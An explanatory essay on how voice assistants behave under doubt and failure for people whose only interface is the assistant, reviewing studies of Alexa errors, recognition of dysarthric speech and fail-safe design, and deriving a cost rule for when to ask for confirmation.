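# How an assistant should handle doubt and failure when it is the user's only interface

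## When an assistant is the only interface a person has

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests, such as setting a timer, switching a lamp on or off, or making a phone call. Assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant run on phones, in cars and in smart speakers. Most owners have other ways to do the same things, so if the assistant mishears them, they lose a few seconds and may have to walk to the light switch. Some people have no other way, either permanently or for as little as half an hour. For them, a great deal depends on how the assistant behaves when it is unsure of a request or cannot carry it out.

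Suppose Ruth lives alone and cannot use her hands. A stroke has left her with moderate dysarthria, which means she has impaired control of her speech muscles and is hard to understand. Between her carers' visits, the only device she can use is a smart speaker by the bed. She uses it for the light and the radio, and she would also have to use it to call for help if she woke up struggling to breathe.

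Ruth is fictional, but her situation resembles a real one. In *A scary incident made us rethink emergency communication methods*, Neva describes how her husband Todd woke at 5:45 one morning to find that his ventilator hose had come off. The nerve disease ALS has paralysed his limbs, and he needs the ventilator to breathe and to talk. He feared that shouting would use up what breath he had, so he turned to his Amazon Echo, a smart speaker. His call to Neva's mobile went to voicemail, because she turns it off at night. When he tried the home phone, the Echo instead started a video call to another Echo in the kitchen. He then broadcast an announcement through both devices, but it was too quiet. Finally he had the Echo set its volume to 10 and repeated "Need help", and Neva came running.

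### Who counts as a sole-interface user

A *sole-interface user* is a person who, at that moment, has no usable way to act or call for help except the assistant, whether the limitation is permanent or situational. Some awkward cases show why the definition does not mention disability.

A blind woman whose phone battery is flat meets the definition if she is alone at night in a remote house with only a smart speaker, but not if she can dial a landline or knock on a neighbour's door. *An ethnographic study of visual impairments for voice user interface design* (Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and Fischer, 2019) describes people at a British sight-loss charity for whom assistants and screen readers (software that reads a screen aloud) were the only way to use technology. That dependence is serious, but it is a looser condition than the definition, because such a person may still be able to walk out and find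 somebody.

A driver may not touch a screen while driving, but can usually pull over and pick up the phone. In a long tunnel with nowhere to stop, the assistant is the driver's only interface until the tunnel ends.

Falls are the clearest temporary case. Amazon's *Alexa was there when this grandmother needed help* describes a woman who shattered her upper arm at home. Her phone was at the far end of the house, her watch could not connect, and she spent nearly an hour on the floor before she remembered the Echo in her bedroom and called her children through it. In another of Amazon's customer stories, a woman slid off her desk chair when she wasn't wearing her alarm pendant. She couldn't reach her phone and her neighbours couldn't hear her, so she used an Echo to contact her building's front desk. A company picks stories that end well, so these show that people can be left with only a speaker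 to call for help, but not how often it works.

People who cannot speak may choose items on a screen with an eye tracker, which uses a camera to follow their gaze, or with a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands. If an eye tracker controls a tablet that has email, a phone app and an assistant, the assistant is only one of the tools the person can use, though they need the tracker to use any of them. If the tracker or brain-computer interface controls only an assistant, the person is in Ruth's position with a different input.

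Todd Neva moves in and out of this category every day. At his computer, he can phone his wife on a dedicated line. In bed, with the ventilator running, he can call down the hall. When the hose came off, he had only the Echo, and that change took seconds. A profile filled in once, at installation, would have recorded his ALS but not that the hose was off that morning, and it would have recorded nothing about the women on the floor. Even a correct profile helps only if the assistant uses it. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five participants reported that an assistant had ignored a physical constraint they had already stated, usually by assuming a non-disabled body.

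### What studies have found about dependence

Surveys tend to ask about reliance on an assistant, which is a weaker condition than having no alternative. In *Exploring the Utility of Digital Voice Assistants for Primary Care Patients* (2025), Rajan, Furgal and colleagues reported answers from 218 patients of a Michigan medical centre, collected between 2019 and 2021, before assistants took on language models. People with visual disabilities were more likely never to have used an assistant (39.0%, against 24.6% of those without). Among people who had used one, 63.8% of those with a visual disability relied on it at least sometimes for everyday needs, compared with 32.7% of those without.

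For physical disability the figures were 45.0% and 34.9%, a gap that chance could easily produce, yet the paper's abstract concludes that this group does not require assistants for everyday needs. That reads too much into data from 31 people. Most of the respondents with physical disabilities had trouble with walking or stairs, and fewer than a third had trouble holding objects, so the average would not reflect the needs of someone like Ruth even in a much larger sample. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, take the opposite view of motor impairment, describing voice as the most viable or the sole means of access for many, though they offer this as background and did not measure it. Their results make that dependence worrying, because the commercial recognisers they tried had word error rates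 above 51% on severe dysarthria.

The older studies describe products that are now out of date. Pradhan (2018), in *Exploring the Accessibility of Home-Based, Voice-Controlled Intelligent Personal Assistants*, read 346 customer reviews of the Echo that mentioned users with disabilities and interviewed 16 visually impaired owners of smart speakers. Besides the expected uses, she found people practising their speech on the device or using it as a memory aid. *You have interrupted me again!* (2024) describes a care-home resident with multiple sclerosis who could turn off the bedroom light through Alexa without asking a carer, and who called this the first autonomy regained since the diagnosis. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) examined long-term use by one adult with Down syndrome at home. According to its review of earlier research, most studies used prototypes or short laboratory tests instead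 of commercial assistants in real homes, and commercial assistants have persistent trouble with diverse speech patterns.

### The path of a spoken request

Suppose Ruth says, "Alexa, call my sister." Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) describes the steps that follow. The software has changed since then, but the order of the steps is still a useful guide. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) recorded Echo use in 15 older adults' homes for four weeks and found that about one request in four failed.

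Ruth first has to say the wake word, "Alexa". Software on the speaker checks for its sound pattern in a short stretch of audio that it constantly overwrites. If there is no match, nothing leaves the device and Ruth hears nothing. When the software finds a match, a ring on the speaker lights up blue and the audio streams to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful program checks for the wake word again. If that program cannot confirm it, the system stops processing the request, and Ruth sees a blue light but still hears nothing. With an optional tone, she would at least hear that the speaker had detected the wake word, but somebody has to switch the tone on. Pressing a button on the device makes the wake word unnecessary, but some people cannot press it.

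Speech recognition turns the audio into several candidate sentences, each with a confidence score, and the system acts on the one with the highest score. It also has to judge when the person has finished speaking, so it can cut off the end of a sentence if the person pauses between words. When the transcript is wrong, the assistant may apologise, or it may fluently answer the wrong question. One of Mahmood's participants asked about Joe Biden's family, but the transcript read "virus family", and the Echo recited an entry on the Mayaro virus.

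Interpretation turns the text into an intent, such as placing a call, and fills in the details, such as whom to call and where. It can be wrong even when every word of the text is right. When Todd Neva said "home," the assistant took it to mean the Echo in the kitchen. A woman in the study by Mahmood and colleagues answered a ringing reminder with "I took my medicine," and the assistant replied, "Sorry, I don't know that." She needed three more phrasings to stop the ringing.

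In the action step, a service carries out the request or fails to. If it fails, the user may hear a stock phrase about having trouble and trying again, or nothing at all, as with 57 requests that the Echo captured accurately but never answered. A phone call may also go through but reach voicemail. Newer assistants let a language model call outside services itself, which adds another way for the user to be left in silence. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), researchers deliberately broke such services. One run ended with a plain statement that the map search was unavailable and an offer of alternatives. Another kept repeating a refused request with small changes and never finished, which would sound like an ordinary delay to a user in bed.

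The last step is the reply, which software converts from text to speech. If Ruth misses it because the volume is low, she cannot tell whether her call is connecting or never started. A reply can also be audible but useless. "Continue in the app on your phone" is a *dead end* for her, meaning a state from which the user cannot proceed with the means available. The microphone button creates another dead end. Pressing it cuts the microphones off electrically and lights a red lamp. Neither software nor a voice command can turn them back on, even after someone unplugs the speaker and plugs it in again. Amazon built this as a privacy safeguard, and it is a good one, but a carer who accidentally presses the button while dusting leaves Ruth with no interface.

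### Uncertainty, failure and silence

An assistant is uncertain when, before it acts, it has several readings of a request and none is clearly best. It fails when the person does not get what she asked for. A speech recogniser can be unsure of a correct transcript, or it can give a wrong one a high score, in which case the later stages receive no sign of doubt. The difference matters because an uncertain assistant can still ask a question, while a failure has already used up time that Ruth may not have.

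A *silent failure* gives the user no sign that the request was missed or dropped. An audible failure gives some sign, even if it's only a canned apology, from which Ruth learns that the speaker has power and picked up something. Silence could mean that the speaker missed the wake word, the server rejected it, the request got lost later, the microphone is off, or the power is off. Ruth can't tell these apart from her bed. Repeating herself more clearly might help if the speaker missed the wake word, but it won't help if the power is off.

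The recordings by Mahmood and colleagues suggest that people also don't comment when an assistant gives no response. Participants reacted to 14.6% of the errors that ended in "Sorry, I don't know about that", and to none of the 57 requests that got no response. They may still have noticed the silence, since some asked again and succeeded.

Whether a failure is silent depends partly on the user. Ruth can see that the lamp is still on, but a blind user may not be able to. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore count confident wrong answers as silent failures in *Position*, an argument about AI assistants for blind people that draws on 778 tasks from 417 publications. A blind pedestrian who hears that a crossing is clear has no immediate way to check. This broader definition makes sense for everyone whose only interface is an assistant, because a fluent wrong answer hides a lost request at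 least as well as silence does.

### Why stopping is not harmless

Engineers have names for what a machine should do after a fault, but they do not agree on what the names mean. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found the definitions in use for vehicles partly ambiguous and proposed their own, built on the idea of a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. For a combination of faults $f$ they define a value $o(f)$:

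- $o(f) = 1$ if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function;
- $o(f) = 0$ if it is in a safe state but has stopped providing its function;
- $o(f) = -1$ otherwise.

A system with the value 0 is *fail-safe*, meaning it stops in a harmless condition. A system with the value 1 is *fail-operational* if it keeps at least its normal performance and *fail-degraded* if it falls below that, like a car that drives home at reduced speed.

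*Redundancy* is one way to achieve these goals, with a spare component taking over when another fails. If one of a car's two steering motors goes slack and the other can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. With *graceful degradation*, a system loses functions in a planned order when something fails, and the most important ones go last. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) gives the main advantage of this approach as needing much less duplicate hardware. A second speaker on a separate network would give Ruth redundancy. A single speaker that dropped music and trivia but could still make phone calls would be degrading gracefully.

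Under the taxonomy, a speaker that shuts down when it loses its connection plausibly has a value of 0 in a house full of phones. For Ruth, who is short of breath, the same fault in the same device has a value of −1. This stretches a scheme made for cars, but Stolte and colleagues insist that nobody can judge a safe state without looking at the surrounding systems, and Ruth has none. The same problem arises in robotics, where *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can be unsafe when a robot is supporting a person.

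A smart speaker that stops working can harm someone who has arranged a home around it, even if it is only an inconvenience to others. People with Disability Australia's *Internet outages and the impacts on people with disability* (2024) describes what happened to the organisation's president, Marayke Jonkers, who runs her lights, blinds and kettle by voice over the internet. When the Optus telephone and internet network failed across Australia in November 2023, her lights came on and she could not turn them off. She was stuck in bed without food or water, with no way to contact a support worker and no idea what had happened. Cloud failures can also disrupt these devices. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reports that a fault in Amazon's own cloud affected Alexa speakers in October 2025.

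If Ruth's speaker can no longer place calls but still tells the time in its usual voice, she may assume it is working normally and count on it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, therefore requires the system to record a degraded mode and keep anyone from mistaking it for normal operation.

### The responses open to an assistant

An assistant has several options short of stopping. It can *confirm* a request, either by checking with the user before acting or by naming the request while acting on it. It can *retry*, either by asking the user again or by repeating the operation that failed. It can *escalate*, handing the request to a person while the user stays in the exchange. It can send an *alert* about the user's condition to someone else, possibly without the user asking. It can also degrade gracefully by falling back to a simpler function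 that still works.

Hu and colleagues want uncertainty to trigger this kind of caution, and they also list pausing and declining to act. Pausing is sound for a blind pedestrian at the kerb, because she can stand still while the assistant gathers more evidence or finds a human helper. Ruth cannot wait out a refusal that way. If the assistant declines her call and offers nothing else, she is no better off than if the speaker had lost power.

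## How often voice assistants fail, and for whom

The most detailed count of voice assistant failures comes from the home recordings by Mahmood and colleagues, who found errors in 632 of 2,552 exchanges (24.8%), counting one request and whatever the assistant did in return as an exchange. Their list of participants' disabilities includes no speech impairments, and studies of people with impaired speech report much worse results.

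### A month of recordings in 15 homes

The 19 participants, aged 66 to 94, each had an Echo Dot at home. Two used wheelchairs, and none disclosed a memory problem. Amazon's logs miss much of what goes wrong, so the team built a recorder with a light sensor and mounted it next to the speaker. It recorded from when the speaker's ring turned blue until ten seconds after the light went out. The researchers then sorted the errors by type.

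| What went wrong | Errors | Fixed on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa captured the request but misread the intent | 204 | 55 |
| Alexa captured the request but replied that it did not know | 130 | 14 |
| Alexa captured the request but gave no response | 57 | 10 |
| Alexa captured the request but replied that it was having trouble | 15 | 4 |
| Alexa did not pick up the request | 69 | 25 |
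| Alexa transcribed the request wrongly | 40 | 14 |
| Alexa captured only part of the request | 29 | 8 |
| Alexa started listening when nobody had called it | 15 | 1 |
| Alexa interrupted the user | 1 | 1 |
| The user said "Alexis" instead of "Alexa" | 49 | 15 |
| The user left the request unfinished | 23 | 13 |
| Total | 632 | 160 |

In 406 of the 632 errors, almost two thirds, Alexa transcribed the user's words correctly but still failed, so a better microphone or a more accurate transcript would not have helped.

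Alexa gave no response in 126 of the errors, or about one exchange in 20. It did not pick up 69 of these requests, and it captured the other 57 but then dropped them. The next attempt worked after only 35 of the 126. The 49 calls to "Alexis" probably belong here too, because the light came on but no answer followed. That would bring the total to 175, which is still likely to be too low because the recorder started only when the ring lit up. If the speaker missed the wake word completely, the failure was recorded only if it came within ten seconds of another exchange. A missed wake word may be the failure that matters most to Ruth, lying in bed.

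Error rates varied widely by task. Questions failed in 176 of 414 cases, and health questions in 24 of 43. Reminders failed in 88 of 251 cases. In 69 of those 88 failures, the person was trying to stop a reminder that was already ringing, often with a phrase like "Thank you" or "I got it". Timers and simple commands worked more than 90% of the time. Requests the researchers classed as communication succeeded in 70 of 71 cases. This is encouraging for anyone who may need to phone for help, but the sample is small and the paper describes no emergency among these requests.

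### How errors compounded

A failed retry counts as a new error, so one problem can appear in the table several times. Mahmood and colleagues grouped each original error with the failed retries that followed it, which reduced the 632 errors to 346 separate problems. In 108 of these, the person did not try again. The first retry solved 107 of the other 238 (45%), the second solved 26 of 88 (30%), the third solved 15 of 44 (34%), and all later retries together solved 12 of 76 (16%). People eventually solved 160 problems and gave up on 186.

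Some of the 186 were presumably trivia questions that users didn't care much about, so people would probably abandon a smaller share of problems with urgent requests. Lack of interest is a weaker explanation for the low success of later retries, because those figures cover only people who wanted to continue.

Alexa started the repair after just 29 errors, typically by asking for the rest of an unfinished request. These repairs succeeded more often than the ones users started, but the comparison is biased in Alexa's favor. An unfinished request is about the easiest error to fix, because the person only has to supply the missing words. The higher success rate doesn't show that a question from Alexa would have fixed a request whose intent it had misread, and in those cases the system may have had no sign that anything was wrong.

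Practice did not help either. The error rate stayed between 20% and 30% in all four weeks, and the share of errors that people fixed showed no upward trend. This was the case even though the researchers had set up the speakers themselves, given everyone a tutorial and switched on a setting that allows more time to finish a sentence.

Four weeks may be too short to see learning. *Interacting with Alexa* followed its one participant, an Italian speaker with Down syndrome, for nine months and usually logged between 600 and 850 exchanges a month. Retries became less common, which the study attributes to the participant finding ways of speaking that worked. Giving up sooner would also reduce retries, so the trend alone does not prove that the participant learned. Requests for music and device control, which made up most of the use, still had only moderate success, and some requests worked only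 when the participant simplified them.

### What a language model changes

The Alexa in these 15 homes was an older version that matched requests to a fixed set of intents. Newer assistants use large language models, which can handle much looser phrasing. In the third week, Mahmood and colleagues let participants try such a model by adding an Alexa skill (an add-on opened by voice) that passed questions to ChatGPT-3.5.

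People in only four of the homes used the skill, mostly around the day it arrived. One man who didn't try it called skills "too complicated, too cumbersome". The four homes produced 64 exchanges with 20 errors, a rate of 31%, compared with 43% for questions to Alexa alone. The two rates are not directly comparable because people chose their own questions. Only one of the 20 errors was a reply that the assistant did not know. Five occurred when people tried to leave the skill. In one case, a woman said she needed nothing else, but the conversation continued until she said "Alexa, stop". Most of the others arose outside the language model, when Alexa cut people off, transcribed them wrongly, reported a fault or, three times, gave no response.

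By a rough calculation, a better language model that prevented every misread intent and every "I don't know" in the main table would have eliminated 334 errors and left 298, or 11.7% of exchanges. The real figure might be lower, since some of the remaining errors happened while people were trying to repair those 334. But the 126 unanswered requests would remain, because they never reached the language model.

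Researchers have barely begun to measure the newer assistants in people's homes. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that places Echo Dots with a custom language-model skill in an assisted living community. The study is still at an early stage and has no error counts.

Their earlier work with Google Home suggests that a company reporting only how much people talk to its assistant would count failures as engagement. Over three ten-week rounds, 26 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, produced 9,328 interactions. The team had taken heavy use as a sign of success, but some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they had been repeating requests that kept failing. In a smaller study of medication reminders with seven pairs, about 38% of interactions came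 from misunderstandings. People would answer a reminder by asking whether the assistant was sure they had not already taken the pill, and the assistant could not give an explanation.

### When the recogniser gets the words wrong

For people with dysarthria, the trouble starts earlier, with the transcript. Researchers usually measure transcripts by *word error rate*:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

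Here $S$ is the number of words the recogniser substituted, $D$ the number it dropped, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words the person said. If Ruth says "turn off the light" and the recogniser transcribes it as "turn on the light", one word in four is wrong and the rate is 25%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words, although some studies cap it at 100% for each sentence. Current systems stay below 5% on typical speech.

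*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of recognisers on impaired speech, a contest that used about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, ALS, cerebral palsy or a stroke. Teams trained their recognisers on some of these speakers and tested them on others. An unmodified version of Whisper, OpenAI's free recogniser, had a word error rate of 17.82%. The winning team reached 8.11%, so general training on impaired speech can cut errors by more than half without any recordings of the person who will use the system.

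That result is weaker evidence about Ruth than it seems. About three quarters of the speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, whose speech is typically quiet and flat. The organisers did not report separate results for stroke, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome because the final test included too few speakers with those conditions.

In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on 732 recorded sentences from eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS, whom they sorted by severity. Four of the services were conventional speech recognisers and four were language models that accept audio. None of the services had been trained on these speakers.

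| Severity | Speakers | Word error rate, best to worst service | Sentences with no errors | Sentences at 100% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9–7.6% | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7–31.6% | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8–68.8% | 9.9% | 27.8% |

The two right-hand columns, which pool all eight services, show that errors cluster, so a sentence tends to come through intact or go badly wrong. At the moderate level, the average error rate across services was about 22% and the average sentence had about 7.3 words. If errors occurred independently in each word, the probability of a sentence coming through intact would be $(1-0.22)^{7.3} \approx 0.16$, but 43% of sentences did. Someone with Ruth's degree of dysarthria could therefore expect many requests to work perfectly, which might make the next failure more of a surprise.

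Error rates also vary widely among people with the same severity label. AssemblyAI, the most accurate service on severe dysarthria, had an error rate of 36% for one man in that group and 65% for another. It also took about seven seconds per sentence.

The services also failed in different ways. The two from Deepgram sometimes returned an empty transcript. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost", a fluent sentence that gives no hint of a problem. It also switched to other languages on 38 of 284 sentences of severe speech, once producing something like Welsh. An instruction to transcribe the English word for word reduced its error rate on severe speech from 60% to about 53%, but the same kind of instruction did not help Google's Gemini models.

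These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the speakers wore headset microphones, which pick up speech far more clearly than a device across a bedroom. The test also left out utterances of one or two words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop", which a user might need to answer an assistant's question or cancel a mistake.

### Human listeners and severe dysarthria

People can also struggle to understand speech that machines fail to recognise. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested human listeners and three standard recognisers on read and spontaneous speech from one severely dysarthric speaker. The listeners and all three recognisers averaged word error rates above 70%.

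Listeners who know a speaker understand more, but sometimes still not enough. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), eight Czech listeners who did not know the speaker transcribed 25 utterances with an average letter error rate of 118%, so they understood practically nothing. Four people who assist the speaker averaged 71%, with a range from 42% to 90%. The best of these four, who had a good idea of what the speaker was likely to say, still made fewer errors than a recogniser trained on the speaker's voice.

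Both studies involved a single speaker, and in both the listeners worked from recordings. In person, they could have watched the speaker's lips or asked a question. A stranger on the phone could ask questions but couldn't see the speaker. Passing a failed request to a person therefore doesn't guarantee that they will understand it.

### Cognitive impairment

Speech recognition makes more errors with people who have dementia, even when they are reading set commands aloud. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) recorded 83 older adults reading Alexa commands over video calls, then ran the recordings through two smaller versions of Whisper that fit on a laptop. The average word error rate was about 12% for the 30 people without impairment, 14% for the 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 32% for the 25 with dementia.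 The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

The gap for people with dementia was widest on commands that control the home, such as lights and volume, and largely disappeared for reminders. People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and quieter speech was associated with more errors. The larger of the two Whisper versions narrowed the gap, so a full-sized commercial recogniser might narrow it further. But participants read from a script, which spared them having to find the words, and the researchers expect a wider gap in spontaneous speech.

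The accuracy figures exclude two participants with dementia who had so much difficulty producing the wake word that the recordings captured few of their commands. The analysis also dropped the only command that placed a phone call, because it caused many errors for everybody. Both omissions are at least as relevant as the reported results to a user who has no other interface. The phone command contained a ten-digit number, which is harder to transcribe than a name, so the problem may not extend to "call my sister". The errors do suggest that a household should store important numbers as contacts.

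### Training a recogniser on one person

The biggest improvements for severe dysarthria come from *personalisation*, further training an existing recogniser on recordings of its user. In the Dutch study, this cut the error rate from above 70% to somewhat above 23%, which was lower than the human listeners' error rate.

Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, looked for a way to personalise speech recognition with fewer recordings. They used a small version of Whisper and the same collection of eight dysarthric speakers as Alsayegh and Masood. Training the model directly on each speaker, with up to 256 recordings, gave an average word error rate of 37%. Training it first on the other dysarthric speakers and then on the individual gave a slightly better result with 128 recordings. Halving the number of recordings could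 make personalisation feasible for people who tire quickly when speaking.

With all the recordings, the average fell from 71% to 33%, but that figure uses the best of several models for each speaker. An average over those models gives 37%. The gains were also uneven:

| Speaker | Before personalisation | After, best model |
|---|---|---|
| M03 | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| F01 | 83.3% | 36.1% |
| M04 | 149.3% | 50.7% |
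| M05 | 89.3% | 57.1% |

M04 improved enormously but still had about one error for every two words. M05's results need some caution because his percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so his test may have contained as few as 28 words. In the test by Alsayegh and Masood, a larger version of Whisper had an error rate of only 23% for M05. The larger model probably explains part of the difference. Another part may be that Raja and colleagues kept single words, which give a recogniser no context.

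More recordings and a larger model can make speech recognition much more accurate for one person. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) reports on a speaker for whom standard Whisper had error rates above 100%. Training on 1.4 hours of speech reduced the rate to 15.8%, and adding everything else the team had collected, including the speaker's own corrections in a phone app, reduced it to 9.7%. The speaker reported a better quality of life and more confidence in speaking.

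That arrangement depends on someone correcting transcripts on a screen, which Ruth could not do without help. Her speech may also change. Raja and colleagues note that a recogniser trained on one person can become less accurate as that person's speech deteriorates. In a French home-automation study, a participant with cerebral palsy said voice control was difficult when she was tired. A model trained on Ruth's voice on a good afternoon could recognise her poorly at night when she is short of breath.

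### What an average hides

An average recognition rate can hide large differences between users. In a small French study, *Design recommendations based on speech analysis for disability-friendly interfaces* (Vigouroux, Vella and colleagues, 2023), seven people with various disabilities used an Amazon device to control the lights, shutters and furniture of a test flat. The device recognised 76% of their 146 utterances. The two participants with speech disorders accounted for 29 of the 35 errors. For the other five, the device recognised about 94% of utterances.

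One of the two, a 19-year-old student with cerebral palsy, spoke to the device four times. It failed every time, and he asked to stop. He contributed four utterances to the average, while the woman who had mentioned tiredness contributed 47, of which 53% failed. People soon stop talking to a system that always fails them, so any average over utterances gives the least weight to the people it serves worst. Averaging over people instead raises the error rate in this study from 24% to about 29%.

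Even an average over people can look good when the assistant is almost useless to a few of them. If 95 out of 100 people have a word error rate of 5% and the other five have 70%, the average is 8.25%, close to the winning score in the Speech Accessibility Project contest. For speakers with Parkinson's disease in that contest, the winning system averaged 9.6% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Since an error rate can't be below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means that some speakers had far higher error rates than the rest.

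The experimenter always opened the listening channel for the woman with 47 utterances, so her 53% also omits a step that she would face at home. The free part of the session included a call for help, "Alexa, help", which would open the front door, switch on lights and announce that help was on the way. The paper does not report how often this command worked.

### The right words and the right action

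Word error rate counts every word equally, whether or not the request depends on it. Zheng and colleagues give an example from their contest, where a speaker said "how do you spell exercise". One recogniser produced "how do you feel exercise", with an error rate of 20%, and another produced "how to spell exercise", with an error rate of 40%. An assistant could answer correctly only from the second transcript. The organisers had fitted a measure of preserved meaning to human ratings, and on that measure the first transcript scored 42% and the second 90%.

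Such cases appear to be uncommon in severely garbled speech. Of the 1,857 transcripts in which Alsayegh and Masood found at least half the words wrong, only 23 kept most of the meaning according to their similarity measure. A very high error rate is therefore good evidence that the request's meaning was lost, but a low one is much weaker evidence that the request will succeed. "Turn on the light" and "turn off the light" differ by one word but ask for opposite things, and anyone who checked only the transcripts would count all of Mahmood's 406 errors after accurate capture as successes.

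*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) likewise holds that word error rate alone cannot show whether a recogniser is useful to a person with a speech disorder. It also cites earlier research in which, for severe dysarthria, recognisers trained on one speaker with a small vocabulary outperformed recognisers meant for everyone. Such a recogniser might transcribe conversation very poorly and still reliably distinguish "sister", "light" and "help", if the three words sound different enough when Ruth says them.

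## When to ask for confirmation before acting

Suppose Ruth's speaker picks up a sound at night that may be a call for help, a cough or a voice on the radio. The assistant can place the call, do nothing, or ask her whether she wants help. Asking is usually the cautious choice for a person with clear speech, but it only works if the assistant understands the answer. Ruth's answer goes through the same microphone and recogniser as the sound that caused the doubt.

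### Explicit and implicit confirmation

With *explicit confirmation*, the assistant asks a question such as "Do you want me to call your sister?" and waits for an answer before acting. With *implicit confirmation*, it names the request while carrying it out, for example by saying "Calling your sister." Implicit confirmation takes about a second and requires nothing from the user if the assistant is right. It also tells a blind user what the device is doing. If the assistant is wrong, the user has to object, and Ruth would have to rely on the recogniser that just misheard her to understand the word "stop".

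*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) draws a similar distinction for an automated receptionist at Microsoft, which could "confirm understanding" or "declare intention before action". It could also wait for more information, or ignore speech it concluded was meant for someone else. Its questions could include the reason for the doubt. If the receptionist says that it may not have heard correctly, instead of just asking "You want a shuttle, right?", the visitor knows to speak up.

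### Weighing the costs

A common design asks for confirmation whenever the recogniser's confidence falls below a fixed number. That treats a doubtful request for the radio like a doubtful request for an ambulance. A better rule also takes into account what each mistake would cost. It needs five quantities:

- $p$, the probability that the user meant the request;
- $W$, the cost of acting when the user did not mean it;
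- $M$, the cost of failing to act when the user did mean it;
- $c$, the cost of asking, in time and effort;
- $e$, the probability that the assistant takes the reply as its opposite.

Acting does harm only if the user did not mean the request, so its expected cost is $(1-p)W$. Doing nothing does harm only if the user did mean it, which gives $pM$. Asking always costs $c$. If the assistant understands the reply, it then does the right thing. With probability $e$ it does the reverse, and either drops a real request or carries out an unwanted one. The three expected costs are therefore:

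$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{act:} &\quad (1-p)W\\
\text{do nothing:} &\quad pM\\
\text{ask:} &\quad c + e\,[\,pM + (1-p)W\,]
\end{aligned}
$$

The assistant should choose the option with the lowest cost.

This kind of rule goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes a Microsoft program called LookOut. LookOut read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar when it was high. Horvitz used utilities (benefits) instead of costs, and assigned one utility to asking when the person wanted the service and another to asking when they did not, with no separate term for a misheard answer. In the notation used here, those two utilities would be $-(c+eM)$ and $-(c+eW)$, so a designer who set them by intuition could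 easily overlook $e$.

People seem to weigh similar things. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), about 120 people imagined receiving an instruction, such as to fetch a pot from a kitchen cabinet, and rated how likely they were to act or to ask. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale when there were two cabinets instead of one, and a third cabinet made no further difference. Ratings for asking were about 4.5 points higher when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. That fits the rule, but the effect of seriousness was small (plausibly anywhere from 0.4 to 8.5 points), and participants only imagined the situations.

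### A possible call for help

For the sound in Ruth's bedroom, suppose the penalty is $M = 1000$ for a missed call for help, $W = 20$ for an unnecessary call and $c = 1$ for a question. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter.

| Option | Expected cost at $p = 0.3$ | Expected cost at $p = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Place the call | 14 | 19.6 |
| Do nothing | 300 | 20 |
| Ask, with $e = 0.05$ | 16.7 | 2.98 |
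| Ask, with $e = 0.4$ | 126.6 | 16.84 |

If there is a 30% chance that Ruth wants help, the assistant should call without asking. Asking would be only slightly worse for a user whose answers it nearly always understands. But for a user whose "yes" it takes as "no", or the reverse, 40% of the time, the expected loss from asking is nine times that from calling. Almost all of that loss (120 of the 126.6) comes from the case where the user wants help and says "yes", but the assistant takes it as "no".

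At a probability of 2%, asking the clear speaker for confirmation is an excellent choice because it cuts the expected loss from about 20 to 3. Asking the other user reduces the expected loss by less than 3.

Setting the costs equal to each other gives the range in which asking is best. With $e = 0.05$, the assistant should ask when $p$ is between about 0.2% and 26%. With $e = 0.4$, the range shrinks to between 1.5% and 2.7%, so there is almost no situation in which a question helps. In general, asking can be the best option at some value of $p$ only if

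$$c < (1-2e)\,\frac{MW}{M+W}.$$

With the values above, this fails once $e$ exceeds about 0.47. At 0.5, the reply carries no information.

Questions are less useful to users whose answers the assistant mishears. The assistant is also likely to be unsure of these users' requests most often, so a design that asks whenever it is in doubt will ask them the most questions.

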